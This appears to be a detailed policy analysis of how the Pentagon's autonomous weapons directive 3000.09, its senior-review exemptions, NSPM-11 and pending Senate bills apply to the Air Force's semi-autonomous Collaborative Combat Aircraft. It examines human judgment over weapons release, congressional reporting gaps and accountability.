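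The services must certify that operators have the training they need to exercise appropriate judgment, and must periodically review that training and the tactics that go with it. Operators and commanders must understand the system's limits under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The United States drew this lesson partly from studies of the Patriot air defense system, which mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The American paper emphasizes that such failures often result from operator error, which better training and adherence to procedure could prevent.

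Finally, anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The machine doesn't have to make the legal assessment. According to the United States, a person could make it in advance by confining the weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, or by programming it to attack only a signal that civilian objects don't emit. Rules of engagement can also be much stricter than the directive. A commander could require CCA pilots to confirm every target with a second sensor, then drop the requirement the next day.

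A pilot with a good interface and proper training is more likely to judge well. But most of these duties concern how well people understand the machine. None specifies how much time an operator must have to consider a target, or how much they must know about it.

### The case that judgment can come before launch

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, writes that it requires an informed human decision before the use of force. He says that it does not require a human in the loop and that the drafters left those words out intentionally. Either a commander or an operator can make the required decision, and the text does not require that it come seconds before the weapon fires or that a person approve each target separately.

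Senior officers have often described the policy as stricter than it is. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, corrected two of them in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on defenses against drones said that policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". Allen answered that no such rule existed and that the directive expressly exempted the colonel's kind of system from senior review. This misunderstanding can keep engineers from building defenses that the Pentagon allows.

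Existing missiles provide the best argument for this reading. After an AIM-120 is launched and turns on its own radar, nobody approves what it does next. People accept this because a commander has authorized the use of force and a pilot has decided to fire. Horowitz asks readers to imagine a future air-to-air missile that finds its target with a computer vision algorithm and can't be overruled after launch. He sees the same human judgment in both cases, although the second missile has a more advanced seeker.

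Horowitz then extends the argument to a second-generation CCA, which he calls a harder case. A commander authorizes the aircraft to attack enemy bombers on a given mission in an active war zone. Its software has passed the Pentagon's tests and shown that it can accurately target those bombers. The CCA finds the bombers and launches its missiles without asking anyone, and the commander who sent it is responsible. Horowitz argues that this can satisfy the requirement for human judgment, although the aircraft would be an autonomous weapon and would need the approvals required for one.

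This is a persuasive reading of the text. The directive expressly allows for weapons that select their own targets, so its drafters can't have meant that an operator must always select them. The comparison with missiles is less convincing for a CCA, which, like the Harpy drone, can search for so long that the person who sends it need not have a particular target in mind. In both cases a human decides to use force, but a pilot who fires an AIM-120 is usually deciding to attack an aircraft that someone has examined, while the commander in Horowitz's example is deciding to attack whatever fits a description.

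### The case for a minimum

Critics answer that if any human decision at any time satisfies the phrase, it constrains very little. Almost every weapon in history has had someone who decided to use it. To rule anything out, the phrase needs a minimum standard for that decision. The three most obvious candidates are time to think, information about the target, and a real power to refuse.

The directive gives this view some support, because it requires the interface to meet its standards so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets". An operator can't make an informed decision about a target from a label alone. The wording suggests that where an operator is supposed to decide, the Pentagon wants a considered decision. It doesn't prove that a person must decide on every target, since the same sentence covers autonomous weapons, for which the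 operator's only decision may be whether to switch them on.

The most common worry is now that people will have too little time to exercise judgment. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised it at a September 2026 hearing in Washington. The roboticist Noel Sharkey offered states a more systematic approach during the April 2018 talks. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) combines a primer on the psychology of human reasoning with a scale of control adapted from research on how people supervise machines. At the top of the scale, a person deliberates about a target before starting an attack. Further down, software chooses the target and a person either approves it or has a limited time to veto it. At the bottom, nobody is involved. A policy could require every weapon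 to stay above a chosen point on such a scale.

The Pentagon's objection to a fixed point is reasonable for ship defense, but much weaker for an aircraft that attacks other aircraft at long range. Phalanx has seconds to stop a missile that is about to hit the ship. A CCA attacking a distant bomber will often have minutes, and if it waits for a human's answer, the usual result is a missed chance to attack rather than the death of a crew. The Pentagon could set a minimum level of human judgment for that kind of mission without applying it to Phalanx.

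A minimum number of seconds would be a poor rule, though, even for CCAs. A fighter pilot who has spent five minutes working out who is where may need only an instant to decide to fire, while another could stare at a misleading display for half a minute and learn nothing. Better tests are what information the pilot has and whether they can refuse in practice. Even with a "no" button, a pilot has little real power to refuse if they must approve 20 proposals in two minutes, or if their orders require them to explain every rejection afterward. The number of aircraft one person supervises also affects how much attention each proposal gets.

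### One shot under both readings

Suppose a CCA is flying well ahead of an F-22. Before takeoff, a commander authorized attacks on enemy fighters in a certain area. The CCA's software finds a track, labels it an enemy fighter and proposes an attack. The F-22's pilot is busy with something else and taps "approve" after three seconds. The CCA closes in for another 90 seconds and fires.

Someone who accepts Horowitz's argument would have few objections to this shot. The commander judged that force was justified in that area against that kind of aircraft, and a trained pilot selected the target through a tested system. The phrase doesn't strictly require the pilot's tap. Without it, the CCA would have been acting as an autonomous weapon, but the commander's judgment could still have been enough.

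Someone who wants a minimum would ask what the pilot knew when they tapped. If the pilot had watched the track for several minutes and a radar plane had already identified it, three seconds was plenty. If the symbol had just appeared, the pilot did little more than approve the software's conclusion. That person would also ask whether the display would show a change in the target's behavior during the 90 seconds that followed, and whether the pilot could still stop the attack. At 300 meters a second the target covers 27 kilometers in that time, and it might turn for home or begin answering the coded query that identifies friendly aircraft.

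The official American view on the second point is close to the strict one. The United States said at the Geneva talks that even an attack on an authorized target could be "unintended" if the facts changed significantly after the authorization, and gave a newly negotiated ceasefire as an example. An approval can therefore become outdated, and the directive requires the system to break off or ask again if it can't complete the engagement in line with the pilot's intentions.

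Under both the American paper and the strict reading, a reflexive tap also involves hardly any judgment, but they differ on what follows from that. The directive says that designers must *allow* people to exercise judgment, and an interface that allows a careful decision usually allows a careless one too. Training and doctrine are supposed to prevent the careless ones. Those who want a minimum level of judgment would rather have the aircraft block firing until the pilot has seen certain evidence, or have the approval expire after a set time.

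### Who is responsible for the shot

The United States holds that weapons with autonomous functions leave no gap in accountability. It has said that machines are not "intervening moral agents", so people can't escape responsibility for a decision by using one. The commander must make the judgments that the law of war requires, including whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The operator and their superiors remain accountable for how they use the weapon.

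This establishes that someone is responsible, but not how to divide the responsibility. In the example, the commander approved a category of target and the pilot approved a label. An engineer set the threshold at which the software attaches that label, and an official certified that the pilot's training was adequate. Each could truthfully say they relied on the others. It would be hard to blame the pilot for failing to question the evidence if they had no way to see it. The commander might never have heard of that track.

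Such problems also arise with crewed aircraft. After the two F-15s shot down the Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994, the Air Force court-martialed only one officer, a controller aboard a radar plane, and the court acquitted him. A CCA adds software to a chain of decisions that was already hard to trace, but its records could make it easier to reconstruct who saw what. That is a practical reason to require auditable technology, as the directive does.

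### A promise stricter than the rule

The U.S. Air Force has promised more than the directive requires. In its July 2026 release, it says that the decision to release a weapon from a CCA belongs "exclusively" to a human operator, who keeps command of the aircraft "at all times". That rules out the autonomous attacks that the directive permits, and it may also rule out letting the aircraft time its own shot. The promise also gives the decision to an operator, while under the directive the judgment of commanders, who may be hundreds of miles away, counts. The directive does not require an operator to stay in command "at all times". A CCA out of radio contact could not meet that requirement if it were taken literally.

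Horowitz's bomber-hunting CCA could comply with the directive as he reads it, but it would plainly break the Air Force's promise.

The promise is also much easier to change than the directive. It appears in a news release, and the Air Force can word the next one differently without asking anyone outside the service. Horowitz notes that senior leaders sometimes say things that don't reflect official policy, and recalls an Air Force official who spoke of a commitment to "meaningful human control", a phrase the US government opposes. The deputy secretary of defense approved the directive, and its first version lasted ten years. But it isn't a law either, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. That is one reason for the Senate provision on human authority over lethal force, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

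The Air Force made its promise in a news release, but it could make that promise firmer without waiting for Congress. The directive requires the commanders who run operations to use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, training and doctrine. If the Air Force built the CCA so that its software could not release a weapon without a new command from an operator, and wrote the same limit into doctrine, a commander who bypassed the operator would violate the directive.

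## The senior review and whether it applies to these aircraft

If the Air Force wanted a CCA to choose its own targets, three senior Pentagon officials would normally have to approve the aircraft before formal development, and three would have to approve it again before it entered service. This review is the directive's main check on autonomous weapons. A CCA that can attack only what its operator has selected is exempt. No public source shows that the Pentagon has reviewed the CCA program or ruled it exempt, although the Air Force's descriptions of the aircraft suggest it would be exempt.

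### Who approves, and what they must verify

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. All three must agree each time. Their approval comes on top of the ordinary tests and purchasing decisions that any weapon goes through. The Department of Defense sets out what they have to verify:

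| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design has the features people need to exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations show that the interface, training and doctrine let people exercise it |
| Time and area | The weapon will keep to the intended limits, or else break off or ask the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
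| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes them | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

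The officials mostly judge designs and plans at the first stage and need evidence at the second. The directive mentions the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" only at the first stage, as part of the risk to non-targets. The officials would see the effects of that logic in test results at the second stage. Neither list gives a maximum error rate. The directive assigns the research under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the drafters evidently expected someone to produce such figures later.

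The 2023 directive also created a working group to support the officials, with members from the policy, purchasing, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff. The group can't approve or reject a weapon, but a military service can ask it whether a planned system needs senior review and what problems the review might raise. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old directive required a review but didn't explain whom to approach or how to start one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". For a CCA, the group's advice on whether an exemption applies could matter more than anything it does during a review.

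### Waivers and changed software

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

The waiver removes the requirement that the three officials verify a list of items and approve the weapon. The requirements on human judgment, testing and legal review appear elsewhere in the directive and apply to every weapon it covers. A service with a waiver for an autonomous CCA would therefore still have to test the aircraft and have lawyers review it, but it could field the aircraft without showing the three officials the results.

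A modified version of an approved weapon also needs both stages again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. New software that let an aircraft approved to attack bombers also attack ships would almost certainly require another review, while a clearer map display would be very unlikely to. The text doesn't specify how large a difference counts as substantial, so the cases in between are open to interpretation.

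CCAs could raise that question often, because the U.S. Air Force can buy mission autonomy licenses from any of six companies at any point over six years. A government-owned software architecture is supposed to let those products move easily between aircraft. If the officials approved an autonomous CCA with one company's software and the Air Force then switched to a rival's, the algorithms would change even if the missions and targets stayed the same. A new review would seem necessary unless the officials had worded their approval to cover any software that passed the same tests.

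It may also be hard to tell how different two versions are. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, recalls the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft. The software only had to hold an altitude and a speed inside a defined area, but it made an inappropriate turn, and Search stepped in and commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand. He argues that such software can behave in ways that are unexpected but correct, and that the military should measure how likely it is to act in a given way under given conditions. A reviewer comparing two versions would need that kind of measurement, since the size of a change in the code might not match the size of its effect on the aircraft's behavior.

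An update could also add an autonomous mode to a semi-autonomous CCA. Unless another exemption covered the new mode, the directive would require the full review, since the officials would never have examined the aircraft. Even an update that leaves a CCA semi-autonomous calls for new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work.

### The exemptions, tried on a CCA

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review: weapons with only semi-autonomous modes; supervised autonomous systems that defend a base or crewed platform against sudden or massed attack; supervised autonomous systems that defend uncrewed vehicles; and autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A CCA that picked out and jammed enemy radars could therefore be exempt even if no person had selected them.

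A strictly semi-autonomous CCA needs no senior review, however much else it does on its own. The pilot selects every target, and the aircraft has no mode in which its users intend it to choose targets itself. DefenseScoop's *Live, live, die* (2022) reported officials as saying that a human would have to approve before the future drones could launch weapons.

Suppose an enemy missile is heading for the CCA, which detects it and fires a small interceptor without waiting for its operator. The aircraft has selected its own target, so it has acted autonomously. The exemption for crewed platforms can't apply because nobody is aboard, but the exemption for uncrewed vehicles can apply if the CCA is on an operational deployment, the target is "materiel" and the operator can step in. A missile is plainly materiel, but stepping in would be difficult. If the missile flies at 1,000 meters a second toward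 a CCA approaching at 250, and the CCA detects it 25 kilometers away, the operator has at most 20 seconds.

The exemption for systems defending drones is looser than the one for platforms with people aboard, which covers only "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the platform. A system protecting a drone only has to be "defending" it. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as defending the vehicle that carries it.

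The exemptions are also difficult to apply to an aircraft that both attacks and defends itself. If the pilot selects every target in an attack but a self-defense mode works without the pilot, the aircraft no longer fits the semi-autonomous exemption, since it has an autonomous mode. Nor is it simply a defensive system. One could argue that it is still exempt because each of its uses falls under one exemption or another. In support of this reading, operational commanders need specific approval to use a weapon in a manner outside the exemptions, which suggests that exemption depends on how the weapon is used. A stricter reader could answer that the exemptions describe whole weapon systems and that this aircraft matches none of them. The working group would be the obvious body to ask which reading is correct.

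A supervised CCA flying beside a crewed tanker would very likely fall under the narrower exemption if it shot down a missile fired at the tanker. The 2023 text exempts "networked" as well as onboard defense of platforms with people on them, so the interceptor can probably be on a separate aircraft. An enemy missile launched from 60 kilometers away would arrive in about a minute, which makes the attack time-critical in any ordinary sense.

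The case for exempting the same CCA from senior review would be weaker if it attacked the enemy fighter before the fighter fired. A jet 150 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters a second, needs five minutes to get within 60 kilometers of a stationary point, which gives someone time to examine it and approve a shot. An attack at that distance is also hard to call local defense, although the directive doesn't define how far "local" extends.

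Both defensive exemptions depend on supervision, but the definition requires only that the system be designed to let operators intervene. Breaking Defense reads the clause on networked defense of bases to mean that a weapon could still fire if the network failed and no human supervisor was on site. The same reading would let a CCA keep defending a tanker after its operator lost contact. That could save the tanker's crew, but the operator would no longer be able to stop a mistaken shot, which was the justification for the exemption.

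### Whether a crewed fighter is a "materiel target"

The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel targets". If a crewed enemy fighter counts as one, a CCA could select and kill people without senior review. If it doesn't, the exemptions cover little in air combat beyond missiles and other drones.

The directive takes its definition of materiel from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has long defined it as the items needed to equip, operate, maintain and support military activities. Older editions listed aircraft and tanks as examples. An aircraft with people aboard is still equipment. The 2012 version of the directive worded the limit differently, exempting supervised defenses as long as they did not select "humans as targets". That wording is also consistent with distinguishing between targeting a person and targeting a machine with a person inside.

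Existing practice supports this reading. Patriot and Aegis both have automatic modes for defense against aircraft as well as missiles, and the Patriot errors of 2003 killed aircrew. The exemption for jamming and similar attacks is a further hint. It requires both that the force be non-lethal and that the target be materiel, so the drafters evidently didn't assume that an attack on materiel would spare people.

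The dictionary and the older wording both support treating the fighter as materiel, and a program office that wanted an exemption would have little trouble arguing for it. But there is a reasonable case against this reading. The exemption is presumably limited to equipment so that mistakes do less harm, and a mistaken attack on a crewed aircraft kills people. Breaking Defense noted that enemy tanks also tend to have people inside, and Kallenborn saw "a lot of vagueness" in the rule.

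On that reading, "defending" is the main limit left for a CCA protecting itself. The aircraft's job is to fly ahead of crewed fighters into places where the enemy can shoot at it, so nearly every enemy fighter within range is a threat. Users could let the software attack any hostile fighter that came within 60 kilometers and call this self-defense. A narrower interpretation would allow the CCA to attack only weapons already heading toward it. The directive doesn't specify which interpretation applies. The Air Force's promise to reserve every weapons release for a human operator is stricter than both, because even an interceptor that the software fired at a missile on its own would break it.

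### Where the program stands

The answer matters now because the program has passed the point when the first review would have been due. For the Pentagon's largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering work. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends work to mature the technology and reduce risk. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive did not cover science and technology work, which comes earlier. Breaking Defense listed the CCA among programs still at that experimental stage.

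General Atomics and Anduril won contracts in April 2024 to continue designing, building and testing their CCAs, and both prototypes flew in 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that on June 17, 2026, the two companies received contracts for "engineering and manufacturing development" and for production. In a large program, Milestone B starts that development phase. Formal development may have begun well before then, because engineers normally complete a preliminary design review before anyone builds a jet. If the CCA needed the first approval, the three officials should have given it by June 2026. The Air Force's release on the contracts does not mention the directive.

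The software is on a later schedule. The companies competing to supply mission autonomy have until summer 2027 to meet the standard for initial operating capability, and the Air Force plans to choose one of them then. If the Air Force had asked for approval of an autonomous CCA in June 2026, the officials would have had to verify the target selection logic of a product it had not yet chosen. They could instead have approved a specification, or waited for the software and delayed the aircraft. The two-stage review suits a weapon whose hardware and software are developed together, but the Air Force has deliberately separated hardware and software development for CCA.

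Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", so the missile tests of 2026 don't count. Search writes that the Experimental Operations Unit is beginning to give CCAs to operators, and that Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of flying manuals for them. While the unit is trying out tactics, its aircraft are not fielded under this definition. They would be once a commander could send them on a real mission, even if the Air Force still called them prototypes, because the definition also covers prototyping efforts. The Air Force has also named Beale Air Force Base in California as its preferred home for a CCA readiness unit, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. The CCA will be fielded when that unit has aircraft available for combat, so any second approval it needs must come before then.

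### What the Pentagon has disclosed

The last clear public statement about the review dates from March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to require the review, or the Pentagon had waived it for any that did.

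Officials became less open after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of unanswered questions that year. Horowitz said the department couldn't comment on particular weapons, and a spokesperson repeated this in September without giving a reason. In August, an unnamed senior official said the department had started the process but the details were classified. That suggests at least one weapon was under review by then, but doesn't identify it.

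The wording of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a regular briefing paper for Congress, changed in a similar way. An older edition, which USNI News republished, stated that the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. The 2026 edition says only that senior officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether the country is developing or has developed such weapons. The new wording may reflect a secret weapon, or just the Pentagon's refusal to discuss the subject.

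The public evidence on the CCA is indirect. Search writes that the directive "technically includes these systems in its scope", but that is true of any armed aircraft with semi-autonomous functions and doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed this one. Search also says the software could one day control the aircraft from engine start to the return to base, "except for target selection and weapon employment". The Air Force's June release calls the aircraft semi-autonomous. Together, these statements make an exemption the most likely explanation for the silence, though the officials could also have reviewed the CCA in secret. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) doesn't help, because it has separate entries for a dozen Air Force programs but none for the CCA.

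### What Congress must be told

Congress has responded to the secrecy with three reporting requirements. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the change.

The fiscal 2025 act added a yearly report, first due by December 31, 2025, and the requirement ends on December 31, 2029. Under U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the Pentagon must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver, those under review and those that failed to win approval, and must date the approvals and waivers. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) stressed that each report must be unclassified, although the Pentagon may put details in a classified annex. The report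 goes to the committees, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it.

U.S. Congress' fiscal 2026 provision, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. This requirement has no end date, unlike the yearly report, which the same provision extends to cover legal reviews. Since the 30 days start when the deputy secretary grants the waiver, the Pentagon could send an autonomous CCA into combat before the committees knew that the review had been waived.

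Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out another gap. The Pentagon must report a waiver's expected duration but need not tell Congress if it extends the waiver. After the first report, each yearly list covers only the period since the previous one. A waiver issued in March 2027 would appear in that year's report but might not appear in later ones, even if it were still in force in 2029. They suggest requiring notice of extensions and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

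A more basic gap for the CCA is that the yearly report covers only "lethal autonomous weapon systems", which the act does not define. If the Pentagon treats the CCA as semi-autonomous, it need not include the aircraft on any of the four lists. A committee member who found no CCA in the report couldn't tell whether officials had judged the aircraft exempt or had never considered the question.

If the Air Force is relying on an exemption for the FQ-42 and FQ-44, the Pentagon should already have a written determination that identifies it. The directive requires the under secretary for acquisition to make sure that purchasing guidance calls for such a determination whenever a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. The first determination should show whether the Pentagon regards the aircraft as purely semi-autonomous or has left room for a self-defense mode.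 None of the three reporting duties covers that document, but the defense committees could ask to see it.

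## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive and the bills in Congress

Within a week in June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, and the House and Senate armed services committees approved bills that would shape the new text. Six months later, neither the order nor the bills had visibly changed the rules for a CCA.

### The order in NSPM-11

On June 5 President Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its one sentence on the directive gives the secretary of war 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update that fits the memorandum's general policy on AI. It also requires a review every year "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

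That policy gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wants to move quickly might count the senior review of autonomous weapons among those barriers. But it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A CCA that picked its own target while a pilot watched, ready to call off the attack, would arguably meet that definition. Nothing in the memorandum requires human judgment over the use of force, so the Pentagon could comply fully without writing the Air Force's promise into the directive.

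Under another clause, no company may have the ability to disable an AI system that the military depends on, or to change it materially without the government's approval. A company that supplies mission autonomy software for CCA therefore couldn't keep a remote switch to stop it from selecting targets. The government will have to ask for any feature in the software that reserves weapons release for a human. Experts trace the memorandum's rules for suppliers to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

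### No new text by December

A news and web search on December 6, 2026, three months after the deadline, found no new version of the directive. The January 2023 text is still the latest public version, and no published change affects armed aircraft.

The Pentagon may have updated the directive without publishing it. The memorandum requires the secretary to "issue" an update but not to publish it, and it orders a classified annex to the memorandum itself within the same 90 days. The defense committees should know about any change, because the fiscal 2024 defense act requires the Pentagon to tell them within 30 days. Nobody can sue if the Pentagon misses the 90-day deadline, because the memorandum creates no rights that a court could enforce.

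Official statements offer few clues about what the update will contain. In June a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive people had always been in the loop when the military used autonomy. The 2023 text does not require that. If the official was describing a draft, the new directive would be far stricter than the old one. More likely, the official misread the directive in the same way as earlier officials whom Gregory Allen had corrected.

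The yearly review may matter more for the CCA than the first update. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. The Air Force wants an operational CCA force by the end of the decade, so the Pentagon should have reviewed the directive about three times by then. A review may not change the text, but if one does, the Air Force could begin developing an aircraft under one definition of target selection and field it under another, and an exemption that was sound in 2026 might no longer apply.

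### What the Pentagon has been advised to do

Jack Shanahan founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to use AI in intelligence and targeting, and later its Joint AI Center. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, he called 90 days tight but entirely doable if the Pentagon made only modest changes, though an overhaul would be hard to do properly in that time. "Speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen," he said. The 2023 text came out soon after ChatGPT, and Shanahan thought the parts that recent AI had overtaken could use an update. Horowitz told the same reporter that the Pentagon had announced an update before the memorandum, and saw more continuity than change in the new policy.

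The missed deadline is weak evidence of whether the Pentagon chose an overhaul or a modest revision. An overhaul would take longer than 90 days, but a modest revision might too if several offices had to approve it. A modest revision would probably keep the present categories, so the CCA would remain exempt from senior review as long as its pilots selected every target.

CSIS proposes a bigger change: defining autonomous weapon systems to include any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent sits in a munition or is software that commands one. CSIS distinguishes autonomy aboard a single drone from autonomy in the software that merges intelligence, assigns tasks and directs many drones at once, and argues that the decision to strike will increasingly lie with the second kind.

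Under this definition, a program on a radar plane that chose targets and ordered CCAs to attack them would be an autonomous weapon system, even though it carried no missile. That would close a gap, because officials who examined only the CCA might see an aircraft that attacked whatever it was told to. CSIS would also bring under the directive any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which might include a program that only recommends targets to a pilot. Such a program doesn't fit the proposed definition, because it can't engage anything by itself, so the Pentagon would have to decide which wording to follow.

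The proposed definition also depends on what the software can do. A CCA whose software could select targets would count as autonomous even if the Air Force never intended to use that ability. CSIS still wants the United States to experiment with autonomy now and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". The wider definition would put more software through review, but it wouldn't by itself require a human to approve a shot. Noah Tan's proposal in Just Security would keep the existing definitions and tighten what counts as a target group, which would do more to limit the orders a pilot could give a semi-autonomous CCA.

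Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, focused on the danger the rewrite could pose to American troops. In a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked six sets of questions and requested answers by June 26. The first was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons, or software that recommends targets. That question covers the CCA as the Air Force describes it. Friendly fire is possible even if a human approves every shot, because the human can approve the wrong one and a CCA will often fly near American fighters.

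Gallego also asked whether adversaries might deliberately cause such accidents. An enemy who could fool hastily fielded software into attacking an ally's aircraft, or civilians near a base, might lead the host country to restrict American use of its bases and airspace. He also asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, which first reported the letter, linked these worries to the speed of the rewrite. Gallego didn't propose wording for the directive, but his questions suggest testing any wording against deliberate deception. A rule that a human must authorize each attack protects against some software failures, but does much less when an enemy has corrupted the information the human relies on.

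### The Senate committee's clauses

On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its version of the annual defense act for fiscal 2027. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, its clauses on autonomy come mostly from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the text. The committee also included substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly.

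The clauses may not cover every CCA. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, concerns "autonomous weapon systems". If the final law used that term as the directive does, it might not cover a CCA that attacked only what its pilot selected. The committee's text seems broader. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That ban could apply to a CCA's mission software whatever the aircraft's category. If the law did cover the CCA, it would be less strict than the Air Force's promise about who decides to fire, but stricter about much of what surrounds that decision.

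The bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and to design and use weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The Air Force's promise is stricter about who decides, because it reserves every release for an operator. Horowitz's bomber-hunting CCA would break that promise, though it might comply with the bill. The bill is stricter about the quality of the decision. The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow people to exercise judgment, while the bill would require the department to ensure that they do. If the bill passed and a pilot approved shots by reflex, the Air Force would still be keeping its promise, but the department could be breaking the law.

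Weapons would also have to allow for supervision by human operators. This requirement adds little to a promise that an operator will keep command "at all times", because a CCA with a working data link and a usable display allows for supervision even while its pilot is busy with something else.

The requirement for a way to intervene or end an attack would bind a CCA more tightly. The Air Force has promised that a human will decide to release a weapon, but that does not necessarily mean the human can reverse the decision. If a CCA flew on for 90 seconds after its pilot approved a target, the bill would require a way to cancel the attack during that time. The clause would be difficult to apply to a missile that has already left the aircraft and locked on with its own radar, so it is easier to read as a requirement that people be able to stop the aircraft before it releases a weapon.

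The clause on fail-safe mechanisms "to enable manual control" is hard to apply to a CCA, whose operators give it broad orders rather than fly it. If Congress meant manual control of the flight, the Air Force might need to give someone flight controls and a link fast enough to steer the jet, though a pilot already flying an F-22 could hardly use them. If it meant manual control of the weapon, the CCA would need a setting that made the software wait for a person at each step of the firing sequence. Either version would add something to the promise, but both depend on a data link, so neither would work on a CCA that had lost contact.

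Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data. The Air Force hasn't promised its pilots any particular information, so this requirement is also stricter, but its effect depends on how "adequate" is interpreted. The Air Force could defend a sparse display by citing experienced pilots' preference for less data. Someone who thinks pilots need evidence to judge a target could answer that a display showing too little of it is inadequate, even if pilots like it.

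The record-keeping clause would probably constrain the program most in practice. Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. For a CCA, that could mean storing the sensor readings behind the software's label, the software version, the score it gave the match, and how long the pilot took to answer. Investigators could then tell a considered approval from a reflexive one. The directive already requires auditable technology, but requiring records of each selection is more specific. Engineers would also have to decide how to handle the records of a CCA that an enemy shoots down, which would be lost unless the aircraft had already sent them to another aircraft or a ground station.

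A clause requiring compliance with international law, the law of war, treaties, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy would change little, because the directive already requires nearly all of this.

The bill would also write the existing review process into law, which would stop the Pentagon from abolishing it. Currently, the rewrite that NSPM-11 ordered could remove the review before anyone proposed an autonomous mode for the CCA. The bill might not affect a CCA, however, because a purely semi-autonomous aircraft would still need no approval from senior officials if Congress copied the exemptions along with the review.

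The review would come with new testing criteria. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, would have to ensure that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This goes further than the promise, which doesn't cover testing, and it addresses Gallego's worry about an enemy trying to fool the software. However, Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Testing the CCA would demand a lot of a smaller office, because the Air Force intends to replace the aircraft's mission software repeatedly.

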